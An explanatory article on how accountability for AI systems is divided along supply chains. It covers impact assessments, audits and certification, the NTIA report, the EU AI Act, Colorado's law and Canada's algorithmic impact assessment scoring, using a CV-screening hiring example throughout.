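# Shared accountability for AI systems: how impact assessments, audits and certification fit together

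## What accountability for an AI system consists of

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a relation in which one party must explain what it did in building, selling or using the system, and another can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Much of the theory comes from the study of governments, where the party explaining itself is a minister or an agency. The theory fits AI systems awkwardly because each one usually involves several organisations. A developer (whoever builds or substantially changes a model or system) may sell a model to another developer, which turns it into a product. The second developer then sells the product to a deployer, an organisation such as an employer or a hospital that uses the system in its own work. Together these parties form the AI supply chain. Regulators oversee parts of it, and the people whom a system affects often see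 only the result. Lawmakers and companies have responded by dividing duties among the parties and by adapting impact assessments, audits and certificates from older fields such as finance, medicine and cybersecurity.

An ordinary hiring decision shows the difficulty. A laboratory trains a general-purpose language model. A vendor builds a CV-screening product on it, and an employer buys the product to sort applications for a job. One applicant gets a low score, and the employer rejects her.

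The laboratory chose the training data and shaped the model's general behaviour. It knows what tests it ran before release, but it has never seen the employer's job description or the applicant's CV. The vendor wrote the model's instructions for this task and decided how the output becomes a score. It can test the product on sample CVs but cannot inspect the laboratory's training data, and it learns how candidates later fared only if its customers tell it. The employer chose the job requirements and the score below which nobody reads an application. It alone knows who applied and who got the job, but it probably could not explain why one CV scored 41 and another 67. The applicant controls only her own CV. She knows that the employer turned her down, but she may not know that software was involved.

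### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must inform a forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts because the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". If a job applicant complains to a regulator about an employer's AI system, the employer is the actor and the regulator is the forum, provided that the regulator can demand an explanation and the employer may face consequences for a bad one.

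Some scholars dispute that last condition and think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be used, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include bad publicity as well as fines and court orders. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, a national audit office can expose waste without being able to stop it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside auditor of an AI system is often in a similar position.

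Several practices that pass for accountability fail this test. A laboratory that publishes a long account of its model has been transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the document. A vendor that consults jobseekers' groups while designing its product has let them take part, but Bovens counts this as input into a decision rather than answering for one. Impact assessments are a less clear case. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, and an impact assessment is a forecast, but he also points out that actors who expect to be judged later will change their plans earlier. An assessment has much more of this effect when a regulator can compare it with the actual results than when the employer files it away and no outsider may question it.

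Bovens asks four questions of any accountability arrangement: who answers, to whom, about what, and why the actor feels bound to answer. The standard of judgement depends on the forum, meaning the body or group the actor answers to. Courts apply legal rules, auditors and inspectors apply administrative norms, professional bodies apply their codes, and voters and interest groups apply their own views. A court would ask whether the employer broke discrimination law, and an auditor would ask whether the product met the audit's criteria. A trade union might think neither question addressed the main issue. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The same conduct can satisfy one forum and fail another, so calling a company "accountable" means little without saying to whom.

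Accountability also differs from responsibility and from legal liability, although people often use the words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes moral responsibility as a concept that overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, a person's role and plain causation. An earlier version of the entry warned that focusing only on liability, meaning who must by law compensate for a harm, hides much of the rest. In the hiring case, a party can easily have one without another. An engineer at the vendor who chose a careless scoring rule bears some moral responsibility even if nobody ever asks her about it. A court might order the employer to pay compensation even though no one there meant any harm. The vendor might have to explain its conduct to the employer, do so convincingly, and owe nothing.

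### The problem of many hands

When three companies have contributed to a bad decision, each can blame the others. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) lists this problem of many hands first among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, defines it as the problem of attributing moral responsibility for outcomes that several moral actors cause, and revisits the four barriers for machine learning. The same problem arises in government, where Bovens describes policies that cross so many desks that an organisation's conduct becomes an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four options for a forum: it can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for what all of them did, or each person for his or her own share. Holding the organisation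 to account is the most convenient, because the forum need not find out who did what, but he considers individual shares far more adequate morally. All four options assume a single organisation. The laboratory, the vendor and the employer have no common head, and treating each company as a unit does not settle how much responsibility each bears for the rejection. Judging each by its own contribution requires evidence of what it contributed, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

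### Assessments, audits and certificates

Assurance is the work of obtaining such evidence and putting it into a form that others can rely on. The word also means the justified confidence in a claim about a system that results from this work. The main instruments of assurance differ in who carries them out, when, against what criteria, and what they produce.

| Instrument | Who does it | When | Against what criteria | What comes out |
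|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The developer or deployer, sometimes with outside help | Normally before use | Questions about whom the system may affect and how, from a law, a template or the organisation itself | A written forecast with planned safeguards |
| Evaluation | Anyone with enough access: developer, auditor, researcher | Before or after release | A chosen measure, such as an error rate | A test result |
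| Internal audit | Staff of the organisation who did not build the system | During development or use | Set criteria, such as company policy, a standard or a law | Findings, usually for management |
| External audit | A body independent of the organisation | Before release or during use | Set criteria, such as a law, a standard or the organisation's own claims | A report with conclusions for the client, a regulator or the public |
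| Certification | An outside certifier | After a successful check, often with renewals | A named standard | A formal statement that a product or management system meets the standard |
| Accreditation | A body with official authority to recognise auditors or certifiers | Ideally before the auditor or certifier starts work | Requirements of competence and independence | Official recognition of the auditor or certifier |

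Much of the rest of accountability uses the results of evaluations. The vendor would be conducting an evaluation if, for example, it ran a thousand pairs of CVs through its product, each pair identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and compared the scores. The evaluation becomes part of an audit once someone who did not build the product compares the result with a criterion fixed in advance, such as a maximum gap between the two groups, and reports whether the product meets it. Colleagues from another department can do this as an internal audit, or an independent firm as an external one. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, is another kind of evaluation.

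The meaning of "audit" is not settled. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, published *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with Goodman as principal author. The report (Goodman, 2024) acknowledges that organisations can audit their own systems but uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. It also distinguishes between verifying a company's claims about its system and measuring the system against wider criteria, whatever the company has claimed. A vendor that promises only consistent scores could pass an audit of its claims with a product that is consistently unfair. Goodman wants audits to test the claims and apply the wider criteria.

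A certificate reduces a certifier's findings to one statement that a buyer can use without reading a report, but it leaves out detail. An employer still has to find out whether a vendor's certificate covers the CV-screening product or only the vendor's management system (its procedures for handling risk), since good procedures do not guarantee a good product. Conformity assessment, a term from product regulation, is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Sometimes the maker carries it out alone, and sometimes an outside body does. In the EU, member states designate these outside bodies, which are called notified bodies.

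### From information to consequences

The only consequence that any instrument in the table carries by itself is the loss or refusal of a certificate or an accreditation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told NTIA that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability". Goodman's report makes substantially the same point and describes accountability as a chain. Disclosures, documentation and access for outsiders make independent evaluation possible. Evaluations, including audits and red-teaming, give regulators, courts and customers findings to act on. Liability, regulation and market pressure then supply the consequences.

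In the hiring case, the vendor might give an auditor access to its records and product, and the auditor might find that women score lower than equally qualified men. The employer could then cancel the contract, or a regulator could open an investigation. The auditor has little to test if the vendor refuses access. Even with a finding, the vendor can ignore the report and keep selling the product if nobody acts on it. Goodman similarly argues that disclosure does not by itself make a company accountable, and that its value depends on the surrounding law and market.

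The chain divides the role of the forum in Bovens's definition between two parties. The auditor asks the questions, and a regulator, a court or a buyer judges and acts. This works only if the auditor's findings reach the second party in a form it can use, so Goodman wants the needs of courts and litigants to influence what companies record and auditors examine.

NTIA based this account on a public consultation that it opened in April 2023 with 34 questions. It received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read each one. That total somewhat overstates the amount of evidence on auditing, because about 1,250 of the comments came from individuals, nearly half of whom objected to the use of copyrighted works in training. Roughly 175 came from organisations or people writing on behalf of institutions. Industry supplied about 48% of these, advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research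 bodies 15%.

### What became of NTIA's recommendations

The report made eight recommendations to the federal government:

1. guidelines for audits and auditors;
2. better standard disclosures;
3. work on how liability rules apply to AI;
4. people, data and computing power for independent evaluation;
5. research into testing;
6. mandatory independent evaluation of high-risk systems, where needed;
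7. a capacity in government that cuts across sectors, which could keep national registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits;
8. assurance duties for federal contractors and grantees.

Goodman acknowledged that the weak point of the sixth is that there might not yet be enough capable auditors to examine every high-risk system. A requirement might therefore have to wait, though it would also push the auditing field to mature.

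The recommendations relied on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (the law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). In another order that month, he directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). By then, agencies had finished much of their work on reports and recommendations. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that this work would probably stand unless agencies replaced it. The plan for audit guidelines was at greater risk because it depended partly on testing work that Biden's order had assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Better disclosure needed no new law,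 so it depended on the agencies' own initiative.

The Trump administration kept some of the federal tools for AI accountability but changed their purpose. NTIA had asked Congress to establish a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept it as a pilot, emphasizing start-ups and researchers who need computing power, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. The AI Safety Institute at NIST, which Goodman had hoped to build on, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes a shift in its mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness. The administration also used federal purchasing power, but not as NTIA had intended. Trump instructed agency heads not to buy models that the administration judges to have a left-leaning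 perspective, as TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives* reported.

Independent evaluation returned to the federal agenda in September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. Each company will set up internal controls, engage an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

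Binding versions exist only as proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, which would partly meet the sixth and seventh recommendations. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A House Democrat published a separate draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

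The accord and the three bills are aimed at the top of the supply chain. Goodman listed discriminatory impact in hiring among the things an audit might examine, but an auditor hired by the laboratory under the accord will assess the laboratory's own controls. Neither the vendor nor the employer has signed the accord.

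## How duties are divided among developers, deployers and users

A regulator can hold the laboratory, the vendor and the employer to account separately only if each has its own duties. Under four common tests, a duty goes to the party that controls the risk, the party that knows about it, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, or the party that profits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the classic case for the cheapest-prevention test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that if the cost of an accident falls on whoever could have avoided it for the least money, that party has a reason to avoid it. The profit test is based on fairness, because a firm that keeps the gains from a risky activity should not leave other people with the losses.

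Suppose that the CV-screening product gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, and that more women than men have such gaps because they took time off to raise children. The laboratory has the most control over the cause, which lies in the training data, but it has never seen a hiring decision. The employer can find out that women are failing at the first stage by counting them, but it cannot change how the model treats a gap. It can only lower the cut-off or stop using the product. The vendor can probably prevent the harm most cheaply. If 200 employers each spent $5,000 testing for this fault, they would spend $1 million in total, while the vendor might test for it once for $50,000. The profit test hardly helps to choose among the three, since all of them benefit. The employer saves recruiters' time, the vendor collects a subscription, and the laboratory may earn only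 a few cents per CV, but from thousands of products.

If the employer instead demands ten years of experience for a job that needs two, it controls the fault, knows about it and can remove it at no cost. Because the answer depends on the fault, the tests work better for single duties, such as running a bias test or setting a cut-off, than for a whole system. The knowledge test also gives a party a reason not to look for risks, since it owes a duty only once it knows of them.

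### Developers, deployers or both

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a chapter of Goodman's report, collects the arguments people made to the agency. Those who would put the main duties on developers point out that developers make the critical early decisions and know things about the system that nobody else does. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, added that testing a model only under its intended use is not enough. A thorough search for dangerous capabilities needs access to fine-tuning (further training of the finished model), which usually only the developer can grant. Another argument is that one correction by a large supplier can improve every product built on its services. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a market in which a few major cloud providers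 supply services to millions of customers.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, took the opposite view. It told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on operators, its word for deployers, because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The hiring case partly supports this view, since the employer, not the laboratory, decides whether to use the product to reject people or only to choose whom to call first. A duty on deployers can also affect developers indirectly, because an employer that faces a penalty will ask its vendor for evidence before it buys.

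A large bank can insist on that evidence, but a shop with twelve employees probably cannot. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) warns that some companies, perhaps including small businesses that sell directly to customers, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A rule that applied only to deployers would make such firms responsible for faults they cannot find or fix.

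NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable throughout a system's life, each according to its role. Testing before release cannot reveal every risk, and a deployer that fine-tunes a model may make it safer or more dangerous. This is the most sensible of the three positions, but it settles very little because NTIA left the allocation of duties to "attention and elaboration elsewhere". Until someone writes the roles down, the vendor and the employer can each interpret "according to its role" in their own favour.

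### The roles in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out these duties. Under the Act, the *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The CV-screening vendor is a provider. Because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, the vendor must manage the product's risks, check its data, keep technical documentation, give customers clear instructions, make human oversight possible and ensure that the product is accurate and robust. It must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the product.

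The employer is the *deployer*. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, monitor how the system performs, and tell the vendor about risks that appear. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

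If the vendor is American, two more parties may have duties. An *importer* is an EU firm that places the foreign vendor's product on the European market. It first checks that the vendor has carried out the conformity assessment, drawn up the documentation and applied the CE mark, which is the maker's claim that a product meets EU rules. A *distributor* is any later reseller, and it checks that the mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions are present. Both must hold back a product if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Neither has to test it, so they are far more likely to catch missing paperwork than biased scores.

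The laboratory comes under separate rules as the provider of a general-purpose model. It must keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that build on the model, so that they can understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties. It must also give documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk employment systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, has applied since 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Until December 2027, the laboratory in the hiring case must therefore give the vendor documents under the Act, but the vendor does not yet have to supply the employer with a compliant product.

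### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still hand over information and give technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

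*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The retailer has very likely made a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. The retailer is now a provider and needs a new conformity assessment.

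Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might apply the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Each could alter who gets an interview, and whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because a broader product description means more for the vendor to assess at the start but less for its customers to assess later.

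A company can also become a provider without changing any software, by giving a general chat system a new purpose. Building a tool that sends in CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist is enough. Schnurr finds the law much less clear where personnel staff use an ordinary office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, then rank the candidates by hand. He argues that a low threshold would turn many companies that had only bought a general tool into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series he was writing in, and companies like these stand to gain from a high threshold. The difficulty is still real, because an employer could become a provider through what a single recruiter typed.

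The European Commission has proposed that a company should count as the provider of a general-purpose model it has modified if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original computing power, so few vendors will become providers this way. Those that do have provider duties only for their modification, such as documenting the data they added, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Either way, a vendor still has duties for the hiring product that it builds on the model.

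### Colorado's narrower division

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A court has suspended enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law. LawFuel reported in June that the suspension covers the new version too, and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described it as still in place in October.

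Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given developers and deployers a duty of care to guard against discrimination. It would also have required deployers to run risk programmes and carry out impact assessments. The legislature removed all of these duties, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that developers also no longer have to disclose known discrimination risks to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days. The remaining duties mostly concern documents, notices and the reconsideration of adverse outcomes.

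Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. When an employer uses such technology in hiring, the vendor must give it a statement of the product's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The vendor must also tell the employer about updates that could change the results. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of turning someone down, explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

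The laboratory's position is easier than under the EU Act. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for such decisions, and not if somebody built the component into a hiring product without the maker's actual knowledge. This knowledge test still has the drawback that a laboratory gains nothing by asking what its customers are building.

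Colorado's definitions also appear to leave a gap when an employer repurposes a bought tool for hiring. The original developer no longer counts as the tool's developer, because an unaffiliated party has changed its use. The employer does not seem to count as one either, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded companies that develop and use a system only internally. The employer still owes applicants notices and explanations, but nobody seems to owe the documentation that should support them. In the EU, the same employer would become a provider, with a provider's full duties.

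### What travels along the chain

NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back their refinements and the system's actual effects so that developers could adjust it. Brown similarly wants regulators to require channels for customers who spot a problem to reach the supplier best placed to fix it. The two laws do better at getting information from developers to deployers than from deployers back to developers.

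| Information | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Down: intended uses and limits | The provider gives instructions for use | The developer gives a statement of uses and known limitations |
| Down: test results | The instructions include accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Not among the listed documents |
| Down: changes to the product | The provider keeps instructions and documentation current | The developer gives notice of material updates within a reasonable time |
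| Up: observed harm | The deployer tells the provider about risks and serious incidents | No duty to tell the developer |

The missing test results matter in the hiring case because Colorado's employer will learn only the product's known limitations, and a vendor that never compared men's and women's scores has no difference to report. The problem is worse because the employer must keep records for three years but has no duty to tell the vendor, even if those records show that women keep failing at the first stage.

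Contracts fill some gaps in the division of duties and create others. Under Recital 88 of the EU AI Act, which DATUREX's *Recital 88* reproduces, component suppliers should give the provider of a high-risk system information and technical access through a written agreement. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. That was a position for talks with the member states, but it suggests that the negotiators did not expect suppliers to cooperate merely because the Act encouraged it.

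Bargaining power explains much of this. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services typically come with standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers, and that providers make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend. A vendor that accepts these terms gets whatever information the laboratory has chosen to give. It may also have agreed to cover the laboratory's losses if someone sues. Colorado voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's own part in unlawful discrimination, and courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. However, a developer that supplied the required documents can still rely on such a clause if the deployer used the product in a way the developer never intended or advertised.

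Terms of use can also shift duties. Colorado exempts a general chat assistant from its rules if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in them. The EU has a similar exemption from an original provider's duty to help. In both places, a laboratory can shift responsibility to others further down the supply chain with a sentence in its terms, and the exemption does not depend on whether the laboratory checks for compliance.

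### Chains that nobody can see whole

All these rules depend on someone being able to identify the parties and what each contributed. Cobbe, Veale and Singh doubt that this is generally possible. They argue that most thinking about accountability still assumes one organisation with one system, whereas products now run on services that other companies control and keep changing. Some universities, for example, bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. The same cloud company may supply computing power to one firm in a chain, an AI service to a second and hosting to a third. Each party can see its own suppliers and customers and perhaps a little further, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the "accountability horizon". Their paper uses examples to analyse how such chains work, but does not measure how often harm goes unexplained as a result. They also deliberately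 propose no technical or organisational fix.

Schnurr's hypothetical hospital shows how the trouble can arise even when everyone complies. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses more sensitive alarms for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its product on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. But the ward system, though unchanged, now receives scores on a different scale from those its maker tested it on, and it may start missing patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has done anything wrong when each product is judged separately, and the hospital, which connected the two systems, may not know that anything has changed.

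Stephen Slota and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy for *Many hands make many fingers to point*, first published in 2021. Participants said that so many parties help design, deploy and regulate AI systems that it is hard to hold any of them to account, and that people without technical knowledge cannot challenge results that affect their lives. The researchers concluded that developers should build systems that people can question and adjust during use. The interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, and participants described obstacles rather than tracing particular failures. Their answers do suggest that a better list of duties would solve only part of the problem, because knowing that each party has a duty does little to help a person who cannot tell which one to question.

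### Open-weight models and AI agents

With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer's control ends before the harm occurs. The developer decides how to train the model and whether to release it, but afterwards it cannot see who uses the model or take it back, and users can remove the safeguards. The control test therefore supports strict duties before release and very few afterwards. Brown also suggests that policymakers consider how developers release such models when assigning responsibilities. The EU has partly loosened the duties tied to release by exempting free and open-source models from the requirement to supply documentation to firms that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. An employer that downloads an exempt model to rank CVs takes on a provider's duties with less documentation than if it had paid for a model.

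The operators of the websites that host these models could help, since they know which models are popular and can contact the people who upload them. CERRE (2025), the Brussels think tank that also published Schnurr's paper, thinks these platforms could be pivotal in monitoring risk and sharing information, and notes that the EU Act barely addresses them.

AI agents plan and carry out tasks using other software, which makes it hard to identify a decision to which a duty could attach. A manager might tell an office agent to "sort out the inbox for the sales vacancy", and the agent might then rank the applicants and reject the bottom half. Article 25 depends on identifying a party that changed the system's purpose. Schnurr considers it poorly suited to such cases, where the purpose emerges from what the agent does and nobody deliberately chose a high-risk use. The earlier CERRE paper found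 that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories and that they shift much of the risk to choices about deployment. This strengthens the Center for Data Innovation's argument, because the employer decides which mailboxes the agent can open and whether it can send emails without approval. But the developer still decides what the agent does by default when an instruction is that vague.

### The person nearest the machine

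Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that this person often gets the blame for failures they had only limited control over. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

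One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had taken over the routine flying that keeps pilots in practice and then left them to fly the plane at the worst possible moment. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern and they do not measure how often it occurs, but the recruiter who approves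 a hundred scores a day is in a similar position.

Lawmakers have tried to guard against this by defining oversight more strictly. In Colorado, a reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the main factors behind the output, and the authority to override the decision, and must not simply default to the score. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only when the technology substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the result. Californian employers therefore have a reason to involve a recruiter in the decision, and also to overstate the recruiter's role.

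Neither definition specifies how long a review should take. If 300 people apply for a job, reading each CV for two minutes takes ten hours. An employer that gives the recruiter only one afternoon makes it nearly certain that she will follow the scores, even though the rejections will be in her name.

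## Impact assessments

Impact assessments exist to make organisations look for problems early. For example, an employer could notice before buying hiring software that its recruiter would have only one afternoon for ten hours of reading. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), distinguishes assessments from audits by what they examine. An auditor checks whether a system works as its maker claims or as a standard requires, while an assessor studies how the system affects the people around it. A CV-screening product might score every applicant exactly as its vendor promises. But if all the large employers in a town buy it, they will all turn down the same people, and an audit of the product would probably miss that.

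### The steps of an assessment

Suppose that the employer assesses the CV-screening product before signing the contract. It starts by describing the system: what the product scores, which vacancies it will cover, and what happens to applications below the cut-off. The description also has to state how many applications the recruiter will read and in how much time, which would reveal that her afternoon's workload is impossible. The employer then lists the people affected, including applicants and recruiters. Some applicants need separate attention, such as people with disabilities or unusual careers, whose CVs may differ from those the product was trained on.

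Estimating harm requires numbers. If 12,000 people apply each year, half of them women, and the product passes 40% of the men but only 30% of the women, 600 fewer women than men will reach a recruiter. An employer that has never used the product doesn't know these pass rates and can only guess at them unless it asks the vendor for test results or runs the product on last year's applications.

The employer chooses safeguards based on the estimate. It might lower the cut-off, have recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs, or offer another way to apply. It consults lawyers and privacy staff, and preferably some of the people the product will score, who may know of harms the personnel department hasn't considered. A manager with the authority to refuse then decides whether to go ahead. Finally, the employer publishes the assessment or a summary, and revises it when the product or its use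 changes.

Timing probably matters more than the exact order. Privacy rules often allow an assessment at any point before launch. Critics cited by Data & Society worry that the results then come too late to affect the design. An employer that has already signed a three-year contract will tend to find the risks acceptable.

### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessments are modeled on the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Under the procedure that developed from it, a federal agency planning a project with significant environmental effects had to describe those effects and the alternatives, publish a draft and invite comments. Courts could order the agency to redo an inadequate assessment, but they could not stop a harmful project that the agency had honestly described. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to make informed decisions, even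 if those decisions are unwise.

Privacy regulators later borrowed the idea, and in 2018 *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker for the AI Now Institute, applied it to automated decisions by public agencies. The report proposed that an agency disclose its systems, assess their effects on fairness and bias, let outside researchers examine them, and take public comments before buying anything new. People would also be able to challenge a poor assessment or an unfair system.

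Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat administers, took effect in April 2019. It requires federal departments to assess the impact of any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, and to publish the results before using the system. It has no public comment period and does not apply to private companies.

### How Canada scores a system

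Departments use an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data carry up to 55 of the risk points and questions about impact up to 52, while the kind of decision at stake carries only 8.

The raw score is the total from the risk questions. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels.

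Suppose that a federal department's CV-screening system has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which makes it a Level III system with "high impact". To qualify for the discount, the department needs 61.6 of the 77 available mitigation points, which in practice means 62. The discount would lower the score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and move the system to Level II. With 61 points the system would stay at Level III, and points beyond 62 would not reduce the score any further.

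The levels determine what the department must do. The table shows the main duties in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft the Government of Canada consulted on before amending the directive in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Human role | Who approves | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister | A general one, published |
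| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister | Also an individual one when the department refuses a benefit or service |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department | As at Level II |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | As at Level II |

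In the example, the discount therefore frees the department from the requirement that a person make the final decision. The same can happen to any project with a raw score between roughly 51% and 59%. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but many of the mitigation points are for audit trails, change logs and documented processes, none of which involves a person reading a CV.

Another weakness of the instructions is that a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit, but generous for risk questions. For example, a department that has never asked its vendor where the training data came from gets the fewest points for that risk. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

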